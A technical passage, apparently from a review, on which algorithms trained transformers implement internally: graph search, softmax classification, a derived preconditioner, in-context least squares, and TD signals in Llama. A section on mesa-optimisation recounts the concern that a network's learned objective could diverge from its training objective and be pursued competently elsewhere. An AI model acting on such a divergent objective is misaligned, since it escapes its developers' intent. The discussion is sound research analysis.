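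Training often produced something other than the algorithm. A standard two-layer transformer was almost perfect on new random 20-node graphs of the kind it had trained on, but it got almost none entirely right when the graphs were made of two separate ten-node chains. The longest distance in such a chain is 9, which the algorithm can cover in two layers, but the network had learned the shortcut of counting neighbours.

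Ye and colleagues trace this to training graphs with distances above 3ᴸ. The algorithm gives wrong answers on these graphs, so training on them favors the shortcut. When the researchers left these graphs out, both simplified and standard transformers learned the algorithm.

Training can also fail on larger graphs for other reasons. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) finds that transformers learn a related method, in which each node's representation stores the set of nodes reachable from it and the layers merge these sets. The transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs grew, and neither using larger models nor having them write out intermediate steps solved the problem.

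A transformer can find a path without iterating the same step across layers. The transformers in *Spectral Journey* (2025) predict shortest paths using distances between learned representations of a graph's edges.

### Why there is no formula to compare with

Ye and colleagues wrote down weights that perform the algorithm for graph connectivity, and observed that the trained weights of a one-layer network approach the form their theory predicts. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise gives explicit matrices for a random depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. Nobody has published such a construction for the DRC, so there are no hand-written weights to average with its trained ones. Von Oswald and colleagues were able to do this for regression.

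It would be hard to write a short rule for what DRC(3,3) computes. The network has 1.29 million parameters, and its gates apply nonlinear functions at every update, so multiplying out a layer does not yield such a rule. Several channels carry the same direction, often shifted by a square or two relative to the board. The outputs also help little, because a puzzle can have many solutions and the network does not always find one.

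Probes and interventions fill this gap, though probes have their usual limits. The kernels add some evidence from the weights, and Taufeeque and colleagues found similar kernels in four more networks trained from different starting weights. But the clean pattern is an average over many kernels, and individual kernels deviate from it. A stricter test would replace the trained kernels with idealised ones and check whether the network still solves puzzles.

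That test might well fail now, because the account is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they cannot explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. Moving the player one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

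## Classification and linear systems with softmax attention: rules not found in textbooks

Researchers have read update rules such as EAGLE off the weights of linear attention networks, but nobody has reduced the Sokoban network to a formula. Small transformers with several layers of softmax attention fall between these two cases in how easily they can be interpreted. Lutz and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to sort points into three classes. The networks had one attention head per layer and no feed-forward blocks or normalisation. They were about as accurate as standard classifiers, but their weight matrices had little visible structure.

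This may be because the coordinates can change from layer to layer. For example, one layer could store a correction for feature 1 in the slot for feature 2, and the next could read it from there.

### Shuffling the coordinates during training

The order of the features and the names of the classes do not affect which answer is right. Lutz and colleagues built this symmetry into every layer. During training, each layer computes

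Z ← Z + Attn(ZΠ) Πᵀ,

where each row of Z holds one point's features and class label. The matrix Π randomly shuffles the feature columns among themselves and the class columns among themselves, and Πᵀ undoes the shuffle before the layer adds its result. A fixed shuffle would have no effect, because the weights could absorb it. Lutz and colleagues therefore draw a new one for every layer and every prompt, so a layer only works reliably if it treats all features alike and all classes alike.

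With seven features and three classes, a weight matrix has 100 entries, but it has only six free values if no shuffle changes it. The feature block and the class block each have one value on the diagonal and one off it, and the two blocks that connect them have one value each. The shuffling constraint therefore accounts for some of the pattern in the trained weights, but training also brought three of the six values close to zero and tied a fourth to another, leaving two numbers per matrix. Since shuffling barely affects weights of this form, the researchers could leave it out when they tested the network.

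They then checked whether the shuffled networks behave like ordinary ones. When they averaged five training runs of each kind, the two kinds' probabilities for the right class agreed with an R² above 0.98 over 10,000 problems. The derivatives of the class scores with respect to the query had a rank correlation above 0.95. The correlation for each example's influence on the scores was only about 0.8, but two ordinary networks with different starting weights agreed no better. Accuracy also matched for networks with 2 to 16 layers and for a range of dimensions and prompt lengths.

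These are good checks, but they test only the output. Networks can produce the same output through different computations, as with the Clock and Pizza algorithms, so the evidence about the ordinary network's internal steps is indirect.

### The rule for classification

In the training problems, each class k has a hidden unit vector wₖ, and a point x belongs to the class with the largest wₖ·x. The prompt contains 64 labelled points, each with seven normally distributed features. A label is a vector with a 1 for the right class and zeros elsewhere, and the query's label starts as all zeros. The task is hard because points can lie arbitrarily close to the class boundaries.

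With two numbers per weight matrix, each layer performs the following update. Point j, which may be the query, gives example i a weight Aⱼᵢ proportional to

exp(α xⱼ·xᵢ + γ yⱼ·yᵢ),

and the weights of each point sum to one. The layer then updates both the features and the label:

xⱼ ← xⱼ + α′ Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ xᵢ
yⱼ ← yⱼ + γ′ Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ yᵢ.

Both the scores and the sums use labels minus their average over the classes. The four constants differ from layer to layer. This rule reproduces the ordinary network's outputs with an R² of about 0.9. Adding a third learned number per matrix, which sets how much of the average to subtract, raises the R² to about 0.96.

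A small example with one feature shows how the rule classifies. Class A has one example at 1, class B has one at −1, and the query is at 0.5. The constants α = 1, γ = 5, α′ = 0.08 and γ′ = 0.1 come from the simulations by Lutz and colleagues. In the first layer the query has no label, so its attention depends only on the features, and 73% goes to A. The query moves slightly towards A and acquires a weak A label. In the second layer this label raises the query's score with A, and the examples have moved apart to 1.08 and −1.08. Attention on A grows to 80%, 89% and 95% in layers two, three and four.

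The examples attend mainly to their own class throughout. With γ = 5, an example gives another example of its own class about 148 times as much weight as it gives an equally similar example of a different class.

Lutz and colleagues compare this rule with mean-shift, a clustering method from 1975. Mean-shift repeatedly moves every point to a weighted average of the points that resemble it, until each cluster collapses to a single point. The extracted rule also averages over similar points, but labels count towards similarity, so two distant points of the same class can still attract each other. The rule adds the average to each point instead of replacing the point with the average, so the points drift outwards as they gather.

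Under the main theorem, the query moves towards the right class, with a margin that grows exponentially from layer to layer. The constants are positive and set by hand, with γ much larger than α. The data must also be well separated, meaning that the query has a larger inner product with every example of its own class than with any example of another. On such data, copying the label of the most similar example already gives the right answer. The theorem therefore does not explain the network's accuracy on the training task, where points of different classes lie close together.

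The same weight pattern appeared in networks trained with 30% of the labels wrong and in networks trained to assign points to the nearest of several centres. However, the shuffling allows only six values per matrix on any of these tasks, which weakens the evidence for a shared algorithm. Lutz and colleagues also found no constants with which the rule reliably separates two intertwined spirals.

### Gradient descent with a kernel

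Lutz and colleagues call gradient descent "a misleading abstraction" for this computation, because gradient descent corrects a classifier while the data stay fixed, whereas here the data move. Some methods that move the data are still equivalent to updating weights. GD++, for example, applies the same linear map to all its inputs, so every step corresponds to a step on an ordinary weight vector. In the classification rule, each point moves by its own weighted average, and in general no single linear map describes the change.

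A paper from October 2025 reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, describe classification with softmax attention as a step of gradient descent. They start from a linear classifier with all weights at zero, which gives each of C classes the probability 1/C. One gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probabilities for the right class, gives the query the class scores

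(η/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − 1/C)(xᵢ·x_q).

The 1/C term lowers every class's score by the same amount, so it does not change the predicted probabilities. Without it, the update is the gradient step from linear regression, with class labels in place of numbers. A trained linear attention layer matched this step closely.

For softmax attention, they replace the inner product with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points. With the kernel exp(−‖xᵢ − x_q‖²/2σ²) and inputs of length one, the similarity is proportional to exp(xᵢ·x_q/σ²), which is the quantity that softmax computes before it normalises. Dividing by the total then acts like a step size that is smaller when many examples lie near the query. The scores become

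c Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ,

where the aᵢ are the softmax weights and c is a constant.

This is only loosely gradient descent, because the step size depends on the query. Ordinary gradient descent produces one classifier that is used for every query. The formula is also that of a kernel regressor, which can be defined without a gradient.

The evidence for the formula itself is good. Dragutinović and colleagues trained one softmax layer on problems with five classes, five features and 100 examples, and fitted the formula's σ and c by grid search. The layer and the formula had nearly the same loss on each prompt, and their derivatives with respect to the query also agreed. The match was less close in ten dimensions, which the researchers attribute to unfinished training. Some networks instead learned the reverse method, attending to the most distant examples and counting them as evidence against their classes.

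The two accounts agree for a network with one layer. In the rule of Lutz and colleagues, the query's label starts at zero, so labels do not affect its first attention weights. The feature updates come too late to affect the output of a single layer. The output is therefore a weighted average of the labels, as in the formula above. The inputs of Lutz and colleagues vary in length, so the kernel is slightly different, but the derivation still works.

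The accounts differ from the second layer on, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave those layers for future work. If the network continued with gradient descent, it would subtract its predicted probabilities from each example's label, so the labels would shrink as the fit improved. In the example above, the centred label entries instead grow from 0.50 to 0.55 and then 0.60. This happens whenever γ′ is positive and examples attend mostly to their own class. The evidence therefore favours Lutz and colleagues for deeper networks.

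The researchers also trained networks on prompts with eight labelled examples and up to 120 unlabelled ones, after moving the classes slightly apart. Accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80% as the number of unlabelled points increased. Logistic regression, which uses only the labelled examples, did not improve. When the researchers replaced the unlabelled points with random noise, the network lost its advantage. A rule that moves points towards similar ones can benefit from unlabelled points, but gradient descent on a classifier for the labelled examples would not.

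This does not mean that softmax attention is unable to run gradient descent for classification over many layers. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, give weights that do this exactly for two classes. They write the labels as +1 and −1, store zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ for each example, and reserve an extra column for the classifier's weight vector θ. The loss is the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ), and its gradient divided by the loss is

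−Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ).

This is a softmax average with the sign reversed, so one attention layer can take the step. If a linear boundary can separate the examples, adding layers turns θ towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

Zhang and Cao obtained these weights by training a single layer to reproduce one gradient step, and then applied the layer repeatedly. The layer learned the normalised step even though its targets came from plain gradient descent, because softmax always normalises. They show what softmax attention can represent and what it can learn from gradient-descent targets, while Lutz and colleagues study what it learns when trained only on correct answers.

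### Linear systems with rotated equations

The same group applied the method to linear equations in November 2026. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, a softmax network receives 15 equations in 15 unknowns, Xw = y, and predicts x_q·w for a query x_q. The entries of X are drawn from a normal distribution. The networks have up to 30 layers, and training penalises only prediction errors.

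Rotations now replace the shuffles. At each layer, a random rotation V mixes the features and another, U, mixes the equations, and the layer undoes both before adding its result. Two numbers, γ and α, then describe most of what a layer does. Let G = XXᵀ be the matrix of inner products between equations. The layer computes

K = softmax(γ U G Uᵀ) and C = I + α Uᵀ K U,

and replaces X with CX and y with Cy. Both sides of the equations change in the same way, so w still solves them.

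On new problems, this two-number version reproduces the trained network's predictions with an R² above 0.98. It changes the mean squared error by 0.0064, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The median condition number of G falls from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. The condition number of X is the square root of that of G, so it falls from about 55 to about 3. Conditioning sometimes worsens again in the last layers, where only the prediction matters.

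An example with two equations shows why adding rows can help. Take rows (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6) with right-hand sides 1 and 0.4, so that w = (1, 2). The rows have inner product −0.8, and G has condition number 9. Adding half of each equation to the other gives rows (0.6, 0.3) and (−0.3, 0.6) with right-hand sides 1.2 and 0.9. The solution is the same, but the rows are now perpendicular and equally long, so the condition number is 1. If the second row had been (0.8, 0.6), with inner product +0.8, the same step would have raised the condition number from 9 to 81.

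A layer should therefore add rows that point away from each other, or subtract rows that point the same way. Adding requires a positive α, and favoring negative inner products requires a negative γ. Subtracting similar rows reverses both signs. In *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, 80% of the trained layers had opposite signs for α and γ and an α between −1 and 1. The median layer of this kind lowered the condition number on 95.5% of test problems.

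The same signs help produce the prediction. Each layer adds a weighted average of the rows to the query x_q, and the same weighted average of the right-hand sides to the query's output entry. Under the two-number rule, the difference between x_q·w and the output entry therefore stays constant. Since the output entry starts at zero, it equals minus the right answer once the layers have reduced x_q to zero. Adding rows that point away from the query shrinks the query, and well-conditioned rows make every direction easier to cancel.

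The errors of 30-layer networks from different training runs had a correlation of about 0.8 with each other, but less than 0.5 with the errors of either gradient descent or conjugate gradient. This is evidence that the networks use a different method, but neither baseline improves the conditioning of its data. A comparison with GD++, which does, would have been a harder test.

### From the network to RAPID

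The researchers turned this update into RAPID, a preconditioner without learned parts. It works on symmetric positive definite matrices, which are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive. Such a matrix A can take the place of G directly. Each iteration has two stages:

1. A random orthogonal transformation mixes the coordinates. This leaves the eigenvalues unchanged but produces new off-diagonal entries. For example, a diagonal matrix has none to work with until the mixing creates some.
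2. Each row finds its smallest off-diagonal entry, which is usually negative, and adds a small multiple of the corresponding row to itself. The columns change in the same way, so the matrix stays symmetric.

RAPID records these changes in a matrix P, and conjugate gradient then solves the better-conditioned system with matrix PAPᵀ. RAPID can stop after any number of steps and still give a valid preconditioner.

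The tests included 31 matrices from SuiteSparse, a public collection of matrices from practical applications, with 100 to 6,000 rows. Before RAPID started, a standard rescaling made their diagonal entries equal. The averages were:

| RAPID steps | Condition number | Conjugate gradient iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94,992 | 266 |
| 10 | 82,688 | 251 |
| 100 | 35,443 | 145 |
| 200 | 18,392 | 99 |
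| 500 | 4,600 | 41 |

The condition number fell for every matrix at every tested number of steps. On artificial matrices with 1,024 rows, 500 steps lowered it from about 10,000 to between 5 and 6. The results of Nyström preconditioning, an existing randomized method, depended much more on how the eigenvalues were distributed.

These results do not yet make RAPID a practical choice. In the table, 500 RAPID steps save about 225 conjugate gradient iterations, and each step takes more arithmetic than an iteration on a dense matrix. RAPID could be worthwhile when many systems share a matrix, because P can be reused. However, by a rough count, 500 steps on a matrix with 1,024 rows take more than ten times as much arithmetic as solving the system exactly by factorisation. RAPID also treats every matrix as dense, but matrices from applications are often mostly zeros, and faster solvers exploit this.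 The researchers leave a comparison of running times for future work.

They prove that a variant of RAPID brings any such matrix to a fixed condition number in a number of steps of order d log d · log κ, where d is the number of rows and κ is the initial condition number. The variant uses fully random rotations and selects each row's partner only from within a small block. In practice the blocks slow it down a lot. On one family of matrices, 500 steps reduced the condition number by 27% with blocks and by 99% without them.

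### What came from training

RAPID draws on what training found, but the researchers supplied much of the method. Their most important addition is the rotation U. Weights of the right form make the feature rotation V irrelevant, as with the shuffling in classification, but no choice of weights can cancel the effect of U. U rotates the equations, which changes the result because softmax exponentiates each score separately. The rotations therefore stay in place when the network is tested, and they provide the mixing that RAPID later uses.

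The R² above 0.98 is between the rotated network and its two-number version, both using the same rotations. All the reported training runs include rotations. Unlike in classification, there is no comparison with an ordinary softmax transformer, so the experiments do not show that such a transformer would condition its data this way.

The rotation V also restricts each weight matrix to one trainable value for the features and one for the label, which leaves four numbers per layer. Training brought the label's contribution to the scores close to zero, gave features and labels the same step size, and usually gave α and γ opposite signs. The attention layer's design already fixed the form of the update, which adds weighted averages of other rows to each row.

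RAPID keeps the sign pattern and the dependence on inner products, but the researchers changed most of the rest. They replaced the softmax average with a single entry, excluded the diagonal, and swapped the rotations for faster transformations that worked equally well. The trained step sizes were mostly close to 1, while RAPID's formula gives at most about 0.12 for 1,024 rows. Running the rotated network with hand-picked constants of opposite sign would show how much the trained values matter. RAPID's success suggests that they matter little, and that training was useful mainly for revealing which rows to combine.

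Combining rows to improve a system was also not new. The survey *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) reported that the search for random preconditioners had been "less fruitful" for square systems than for other problems. But *Kaczmarz Kac Walk* (Steinerberger, 2024) had already proposed a method similar to RAPID, which the RAPID paper does not cite. The method picks two equations at random, subtracts from one row its component along the other, and rescales the result to length one. It adjusts the right-hand side to match, so the solution stays the same.

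Steinerberger estimates that very small singular values grow by a factor of about exp(k/n²) after k steps on n equations, which agrees well with simulations for n = 100. At that size, multiplying them by 2.7 takes 10,000 steps, though each step changes only one row. Steinerberger left open whether the method would be useful in practice. RAPID changes all rows in every step and chooses their partners by inner product instead of at random.

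## Next-token training and pretrained language models

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt matrix put each input next to its label and marked the query. A language model reads one long sequence without this formatting and is trained to predict the next token, the word or piece of a word that fills one column. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tested whether a solver still emerges under this kind of training, using sequences of numerical vectors instead of text.

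### Sequences from a linear system

For every sequence, a program draws a random orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. It then draws a starting vector s₁ and generates the rest by

sₜ₊₁ = W sₜ + noise.

The network predicts the next vector at every position. Because W changes with each sequence, the network has to estimate it from the vectors it has already read. This is linear regression again, with each vector sₜ as an input and the next vector sₜ₊₁ as its label. But no column of the prompt holds an input together with its label.

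The trained networks build these pairs in their first layer. A linear probe on that layer's output at position 50 recovered the vector at position 49 almost perfectly, but its error rose quickly for older vectors. The attention weights were consistent with this result: they fell on the current and previous positions, regardless of which vectors were there.

In a harder version, the network saw only part of the system's state. If the state has ten numbers and each observation reveals five, one observation does not determine the next, but two consecutive ones generally do. Regression on several concatenated observations can therefore still predict the next one. Networks trained on such systems kept about four earlier observations available in each column, as this method would require. When the systems were nonlinear, the early feed-forward blocks learned features similar to those that generated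 the data, so the later layers could again fit a linear model.

To study the regression itself, von Oswald and colleagues supplied the pairs directly and trained a single linear attention layer. The trained layer performed one gradient descent step almost exactly, with the weights the construction predicts. The match became perfect when they fitted the starting estimate as well as the step size.

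One step works poorly here because the layer sums the pairs without dividing by their number. For example, if the vectors are single numbers and W = −1, the sequence is 1, −1, 1, −1, ... and each pair adds −1 to the sum. A step size of 1/3 gives the correct W after three pairs but −2 after six, so no single step size suits every position.

Stacking several such layers does not produce ordinary gradient descent either. In a language model, a column can attend only to itself and earlier columns, since it could otherwise copy the answer. Column 10 corrects its label using a handful of pairs, while column 50 uses nearly fifty. Column 50 then sums errors that come from many different estimates of W, so the sum is not the gradient at any one of them.

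Von Oswald and colleagues give a construction that avoids this. With a penalty of strength 1/λ, the ridge-regression prediction is

(Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ) q, where q = (Σᵢ sᵢsᵢᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹ sₜ.

Most of the layers work out q. Writing H for the matrix in the second bracket, they repeat

q ← q + α(sₜ − Hq) + β(q − previous q),

which is Chebyshev iteration, a classical method for linear equations with a momentum term. A last layer multiplies q by the first bracket, which amounts to one gradient step. Like GD++, the method improves the conditioning of the problem, but it leaves the examples unchanged and gives each column its own q. Columns that have seen different numbers of examples therefore do not disturb one another.

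### How far the deeper networks match

In six-layer linear attention networks, the trained weights were regular enough that 16 numbers per attention head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy. The resulting formula was still too convoluted to compare with the construction term by term, so the researchers used one probe for the next vector and another for q. Both probes were more accurate in deeper layers and on longer sequences. The network's prediction error also stayed close to that of six steps of the construction at every sequence length, even though the researchers had tuned the construction's constants for accuracy rather than similarity to the network.

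They found the same in standard transformers with softmax, feed-forward blocks and normalisation. Networks with three and seven layers had nearly the same errors as three and seven steps of the construction, respectively. This is good evidence that the layers gradually solve a least-squares problem. The evidence for Chebyshev iteration is weaker, because another solver of similar speed would give similar error curves, and the probes show only that the information is present.

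The main rival explanation is an induction head, a two-layer circuit already known from language models. Its first layer also joins each token to the one before. Its second layer matches the current input to similar earlier ones and predicts what followed them. For vectors, the second layer averages the vectors that followed earlier inputs, using softmax weights, which is kernel regression and requires no estimate of W.

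Two results count against it. First, von Oswald and colleagues replaced individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to give the same outputs. For vectors with many dimensions, this barely changed the network's error, except when they replaced the first layer. A layer that singles out the most similar input would depend on the softmax. Second, finding a similar past input becomes much harder as the number of dimensions grows. The error of kernel regression therefore rose, while the error of least squares hardly changed.

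In the most telling test, the researchers gave the networks a task they had never seen, ordinary regression problems written as x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, with y = Wx. The networks' error rose briefly before falling as they read more examples. A network that pairs every vector with its successor would do this, because it correctly pairs x₁ with y₁ but then also pairs y₁ with x₂, which are unrelated. Least squares on all successive pairs showed the same early rise. Inserting a separator token between examples, and training only that token, improved the predictions considerably. The proposed algorithm accounts for a specific error, which is harder to explain by coincidence than a match on accurate answers.

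### Building the solver into a layer

If transformers spend many layers on least squares, an architecture could do the same work in one. Von Oswald and colleagues designed a mesa-layer, in which each attention head finds the matrix Φ that minimises

½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ‖Φ‖²/(2λ)

and applies it to the current query. In attention, every column produces a key k, which other columns' queries are compared with, and a value v, which it passes on. The mesa-layer treats them as the inputs and labels of a regression problem. One softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer predicted the synthetic sequences better than a seven-layer transformer. The researchers take this as support for their account, but an exact least-squares solver would do well on these problems whatever method ordinary transformers use.

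The original mesa-layer updates an inverse matrix token by token, so training cannot process a sequence in parallel. *MesaNet* (2025) makes parallel training possible by solving the least-squares problems with conjugate gradient, and applies the layer to language. Its advantage over simpler designs is less clear on language. It scored within two percentage points of DeltaNet, which takes a single gradient step per token, on all but one of a set of standard benchmarks. A network whose attention reached back only 64 tokens also came close on several benchmarks, so these benchmarks hardly test how well a model learns from a long context.

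### Mirror descent for discrete tokens

Text consists of discrete symbols, so squared error is not the natural measure for it. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which the next symbol depends on one of several earlier positions. For example, it might depend on one position 70% of the time and on another 30%. The network has to infer these hidden mixture weights from the sequence.

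Mixture weights must stay positive and add up to one, and an ordinary gradient step can break both conditions. Mirror descent, in its usual form for such weights, avoids this by multiplying each weight by the exponential of its gradient step and then rescaling them all. Suppose two positions start with weights of ½, and the first gives the symbol that came next a probability of 0.6 while the second gives it 0.2, for an average of 0.4. The gradient of the log-likelihood is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for the first weight and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for the second. With a step size of 1, the new weights are proportional to e^1.5 and e^0.5, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. Softmax also exponentiates and rescales, so this solver suits attention well.

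D'Angelo and Flammarion construct a three-layer transformer that performs one step of mirror descent exactly, and prove that the result approximates the best possible predictor to first order. Transformers trained from random weights closely matched the construction in their predictions, attention patterns and learned transition probabilities, which is evidence that they learned to perform a single step of mirror descent. Deeper transformers performed about as well as several steps, but this alone does not show that they use mirror descent.

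### What mesa-optimisation means

Von Oswald and colleagues call the regression solver inside their networks a mesa-optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is the base optimiser, because it searches for good weights. If the trained network is also an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective is the mesa-objective.

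Hubinger and colleagues' safety concern was that a network's mesa-objective could match the training objective on the training data but differ from it elsewhere. The network would then competently pursue an objective its developers did not intend.

The regression networks fit only part of this definition. They improve an estimate by following the gradient of an error, and nobody programmed them to do so. But the estimate is a matrix that the network uses for one prediction and then discards. The network does not choose between actions or have preferences about what happens in the world. It also does not need to represent its objective, because its layers compute a formula that equals the gradient of the squared error without computing the squared error or checking whether it has gone down. The Sokoban network fits the definition better, since its competing paths determine what it does, although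 the evidence that it evaluates them is weak.

The regression networks show, on a very small scale, how an internal objective can differ from the task. Given the sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, they still fit every successive pair, including meaningless ones such as (y₁, x₂), because doing so was correct during training. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their networks as a toy model of mesa-optimisation and say the phenomenon needs more study outside such controlled settings. Fitting a regression within a context does not imply pursuing a goal across contexts, and their experiments do not test whether the networks do so.

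### The claim that GPT models perform gradient descent

Large language models can also learn tasks in context, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, proposed that they do so by implicit finetuning, meaning that reading the examples has the same effect as training on them by gradient descent. Their argument starts from an identity for linear attention:

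(W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q = W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q).

On the right, W₀q is the output without examples, and attention to the examples adds the sum. On the left, the examples instead change the weight matrix from W₀ to W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. A gradient step on a linear layer also changes its weights by a sum of this form, with error signals in place of the values vᵢ, so Dai and colleagues call the values meta-gradients.

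Dai and colleagues' identity is correct, but it holds for any keys and values, including those of a network with random weights. This sum is always the gradient step of some function, for example −Σᵢ vᵢ·(Wkᵢ), but lowering that function need not improve the predictions. In the regression constructions, the sum is a step towards a better fit because the values are the parts of the labels that the current estimate does not explain. The identity does not specify what the values contain. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the same sum as a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the link between a key and a value that occur together and does not compute an error. The identity also leaves out the softmax that GPT models use.

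The claim about real models so depends on the experiments. Dai and colleagues compared GPT models that read examples in the prompt with copies finetuned on the same examples, and found that reading the examples and finetuning on them changed the models' predictions and attention in similar ways. They also added momentum to attention, by analogy with gradient descent, and this improved performance. The analogy is therefore useful for designing models, but the improvement does not show what the original attention layers compute.

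*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch et al., 2023) re-examined the comparison and found problems with its metrics and baselines. Untrained models, which cannot learn from examples in the prompt, reached similar scores, so a high score is not evidence of a learned algorithm. The paper also points out that finetuning updates a lower layer using the error at the output, whereas in a single forward pass the lower layer runs before that error can be computed. Changing finetuning so that each layer used only the information available to it at that point in the forward pass significantly increased its similarity to in-context learning.

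*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen et al., 2023) argues against extending the results on small networks to language models. The small networks were trained directly on regression problems, whereas language models are trained on natural text. The hand-written weights in the constructions also have properties that the weights of real models lack. In experiments with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, putting examples in the prompt changed the model's output probabilities differently from finetuning on those examples, and the size of this difference depended on the dataset and the number of examples.

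Shen and colleagues also found that in-context learning and gradient descent differ in how sensitive they are to the order of the examples. A gradient step on all examples at once adds up their contributions, so their order cannot matter, but language models' answers do change with the order. This rules out plain gradient descent on the whole set of examples, but not every iterative solver. When a column can attend only to earlier columns, it treats early and late examples differently, so the stacked gradient steps that von Oswald and colleagues considered for their sequence models would depend on order.

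The two sides are also partly discussing different hypotheses. In the synthetic sequence models, the solver adjusts a small linear model that exists only in the activations. Comparing a language model with a finetuned copy instead tests whether reading examples has an effect similar to changing the model's own weights. Even if it does not, the language model could still fit a smaller model internally, but no experiment in this dispute has identified one. For pretrained models, Dai and colleagues' account is at best a useful way to describe linear attention.

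### Temporal-difference signals in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for the TD error inside Meta's Llama 3 70B, instead of comparing the model's overall behaviour with training. Small linear attention networks store this quantity in the reward row of their prompt matrix.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach one of two states, an apple or an orange, and then chose left or right again to receive points. The first choice earned no points, so choosing well required estimating the value of the next state. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random moves in the first seven rounds, and often found the best strategy. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance. Q-learning described Llama's choices better than a model that learned only from immediate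 rewards (negative log-likelihood of 2,729 versus 2,864; lower is better).

Llama represents each token with 8,192 numbers, and a concept is usually spread over many of them. Demircan and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite these numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 blocks in every task. They then searched for features whose activity rose and fell with the TD error of a Q-learning program given the same events, and switched those features off.

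| Task | Correlation with TD error | Effect of switching features off |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step choice | 0.58 | Fewer points, and choices less like Q-learning |
| Predicting moves on a 5 × 5 grid | At least 0.75 for each of four features | Worse predictions |
| Random walk on a graph | 0.60 | Accuracy falls from 24.3% to 18.9% |

In the grid task, Llama predicted a Q-learning program's next move from its earlier moves and rewards. The predictions were better with the true rewards than with random ones, so Llama was not just continuing a pattern of moves. Switching off the four features made the predictions significantly worse, but switching off the features with the lowest correlations had little effect.

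The graph task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk over 15 nodes, named after everyday objects and arranged in three groups. Each node had four neighbours, so no method could predict the next node correctly more than 25% of the time. Instead of future reward, TD learning can estimate how often the walk will soon visit each node, which is called the successor representation. Llama's features correlated more strongly with these estimates (up to 0.62) than with a table of transition probabilities (0.49). The gap was much larger for the matching error signals, at 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for a measure of how surprising each step was.

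The interventions show that Llama uses these features, rather than that they merely correlate with TD errors. Setting the feature from the two-step task to a strongly negative value also weakened later features that tracked values and TD errors. But the evidence that these features represent TD errors is weaker. The correlation of 0.58 was the best among thousands of features in each of 80 blocks, yet it leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. In the two-step task, the researchers averaged the TD error over the last four transitions, partly because this fitted Llama's activations well. Features with very low correlations are also a weak control, because some of them may do little in any task. Switching off equally active features that track something else would be a stricter control.

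The result also concerns a different kind of iteration from the one in the small networks, where every layer performs a TD update over the whole prompt, so the estimates improve with depth. Demircan and colleagues compared Llama with a program whose estimates improve as it goes through the text, one event after another. A feature that tracks this program does not show that successive layers act as successive TD steps. The researchers found a signal that resembles one variable of the algorithm and has causal effects on behaviour, but they say they have not found the circuits that compute the error or use it to update the values.

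### Optimal transport in translation and between layers

An observation about language partly motivated Daneshmand's construction for sorting, in which softmax layers run gradient descent on the dual problem. Daneshmand gave multilingual BERT, a pretrained 12-layer model, one English sentence and its French translation. The word vectors from the first layer define a transport problem between the English and French words, and the optimal matching paired words with the same meaning. The model's attention between the two sentences, averaged over heads, was closer to this matching at layer 6 than at layer 1, and closer still at layer 12. Daneshmand reports that a larger test, on 10,000 translated sentences with the translation model Marian, supports the observation.

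This correlation has an obvious alternative explanation. The optimal matching is also the correct word-by-word translation, so attention that links words with the same meaning will approach it, however the model finds those links. Sentences where the optimal matching and the correct translation differ, such as those in which the nearest French word vector belongs to the wrong word, would be more informative. Multilingual BERT also learned to fill in missing words, not to translate, and it received both sentences in this example. Nobody has shown that either model stores anything like the dual variables u and v that the construction needs.

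Earlier work on translation models also found much less orderly attention. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021) examined the attention from the translation being written to the source sentence. This attention systematically picked the wrong words because it relied mainly on uninformative source tokens. The models used these tokens to regulate how much the source contributed to a prediction, compared with the words already written. This attention does not resemble a transport plan, in which every source word must receive a fixed share. Daneshmand's plots may look cleaner because they average over heads or show a different part of the model, but then the match depends on those choices.

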